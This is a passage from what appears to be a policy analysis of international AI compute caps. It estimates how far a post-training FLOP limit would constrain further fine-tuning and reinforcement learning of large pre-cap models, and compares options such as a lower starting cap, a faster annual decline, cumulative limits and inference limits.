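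These percentages overstate how much the limit would prevent, because the compute needed for fine-tuning depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens, and a larger model doesn't necessarily need more examples. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the standard 20 tokens per parameter would have about 2 trillion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP would be enough to fine-tune it on about 8 billion tokens. Toolformer learned to use its tools from 262 million tokens. The 1.3 million reasoning examples in Boizard and colleagues' experiment would also fit within the 8 billion, assuming 5,000 tokens each.

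Reinforcement learning would reach the limit sooner. At 8 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and learn from it, the same model could process about 6 billion tokens. That is enough for fewer than 600 cycles of 768 attempts at 14,000 tokens each, and training runs often use thousands of cycles. A model with fewer active parameters could complete more. The limit would therefore block another large round of reasoning training on the biggest pre-cap models but allow a good deal of targeted fine-tuning. It would not affect scaffolding or longer inference.

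The post-training limit would also have to fall as methods improved. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below the draft's reporting threshold after just over two years and reach 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP after three.

### Which option offsets which gain

| Option | Better pretraining | Better post-training | Longer inference and scaffolding | Effect on pre-cap models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
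| Lower starting cap | Offsets known gains | Offsets known gains | Offsets known gains | None |
| Faster fall | Offsets later gains | Offsets later gains | Offsets later gains | None |
| Separate post-training limit | None | Blocks large runs | None | Blocks large modifications |
| Cumulative total | None | Stops repeated runs from adding up | None | Bars further training of any model already over the cap, unless it has its own allowance |
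| Inference limit | None | None | Limits the gain if enforceable | Limits what they can do when running |

A lower starting cap is the right correction for gains that already exist, including those from early reasoning training. To account for later gains, the cap should fall faster, but nobody knows the right rate. If negotiators lowered the cap by 3x a year and the right rate was 6x, new models after three years would have eight times the effective compute the negotiators intended. If they chose 6x and the right rate was 3x, the cap after three years would be eight times lower than necessary.

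*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous record. For instance, if a monitored run matched the reference level with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, the cap would drop from 10^24 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If inspectors tested the model with its full post-training, good tools and a large token budget, they would measure all the gains together and avoid counting any of them twice. The cap would fall only after somebody had built such a model, so the rule needs a safety margin. It would also miss improvements that developers kept hidden.

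A fixed schedule has a political advantage because neither the United States nor China could alone veto a decline already written into the agreement. Test results could then speed up or slow down the decline. Lowering the cap by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, with such adjustments, seems more defensible than lowering it by a factor of 60, which would soon prohibit almost all training based on a few noisy trends.

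Neither correction helps with pre-cap models, and few proposals address them. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four specify compute thresholds, and only MIRI's draft sets a numerical limit on post-training. That limit would work better if it applied to each model's cumulative post-training rather than to each run. Applying the main cap to a model's cumulative training compute would be too restrictive on its own, since a pre-cap model above 10^24 FLOP would have no allowance left even for a minor safety fix.

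Only a limit on inference would restrict the gains that pre-cap models get from longer thinking and better scaffolding. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference take a lot of compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. For a single task, though, a small cluster is usually enough. Delaying the cap makes the problem worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so each year without a cap could leave behind pre-cap models with five times as much training compute. Governments worried about those models would gain more from starting the cap earlier than from lowering it faster.
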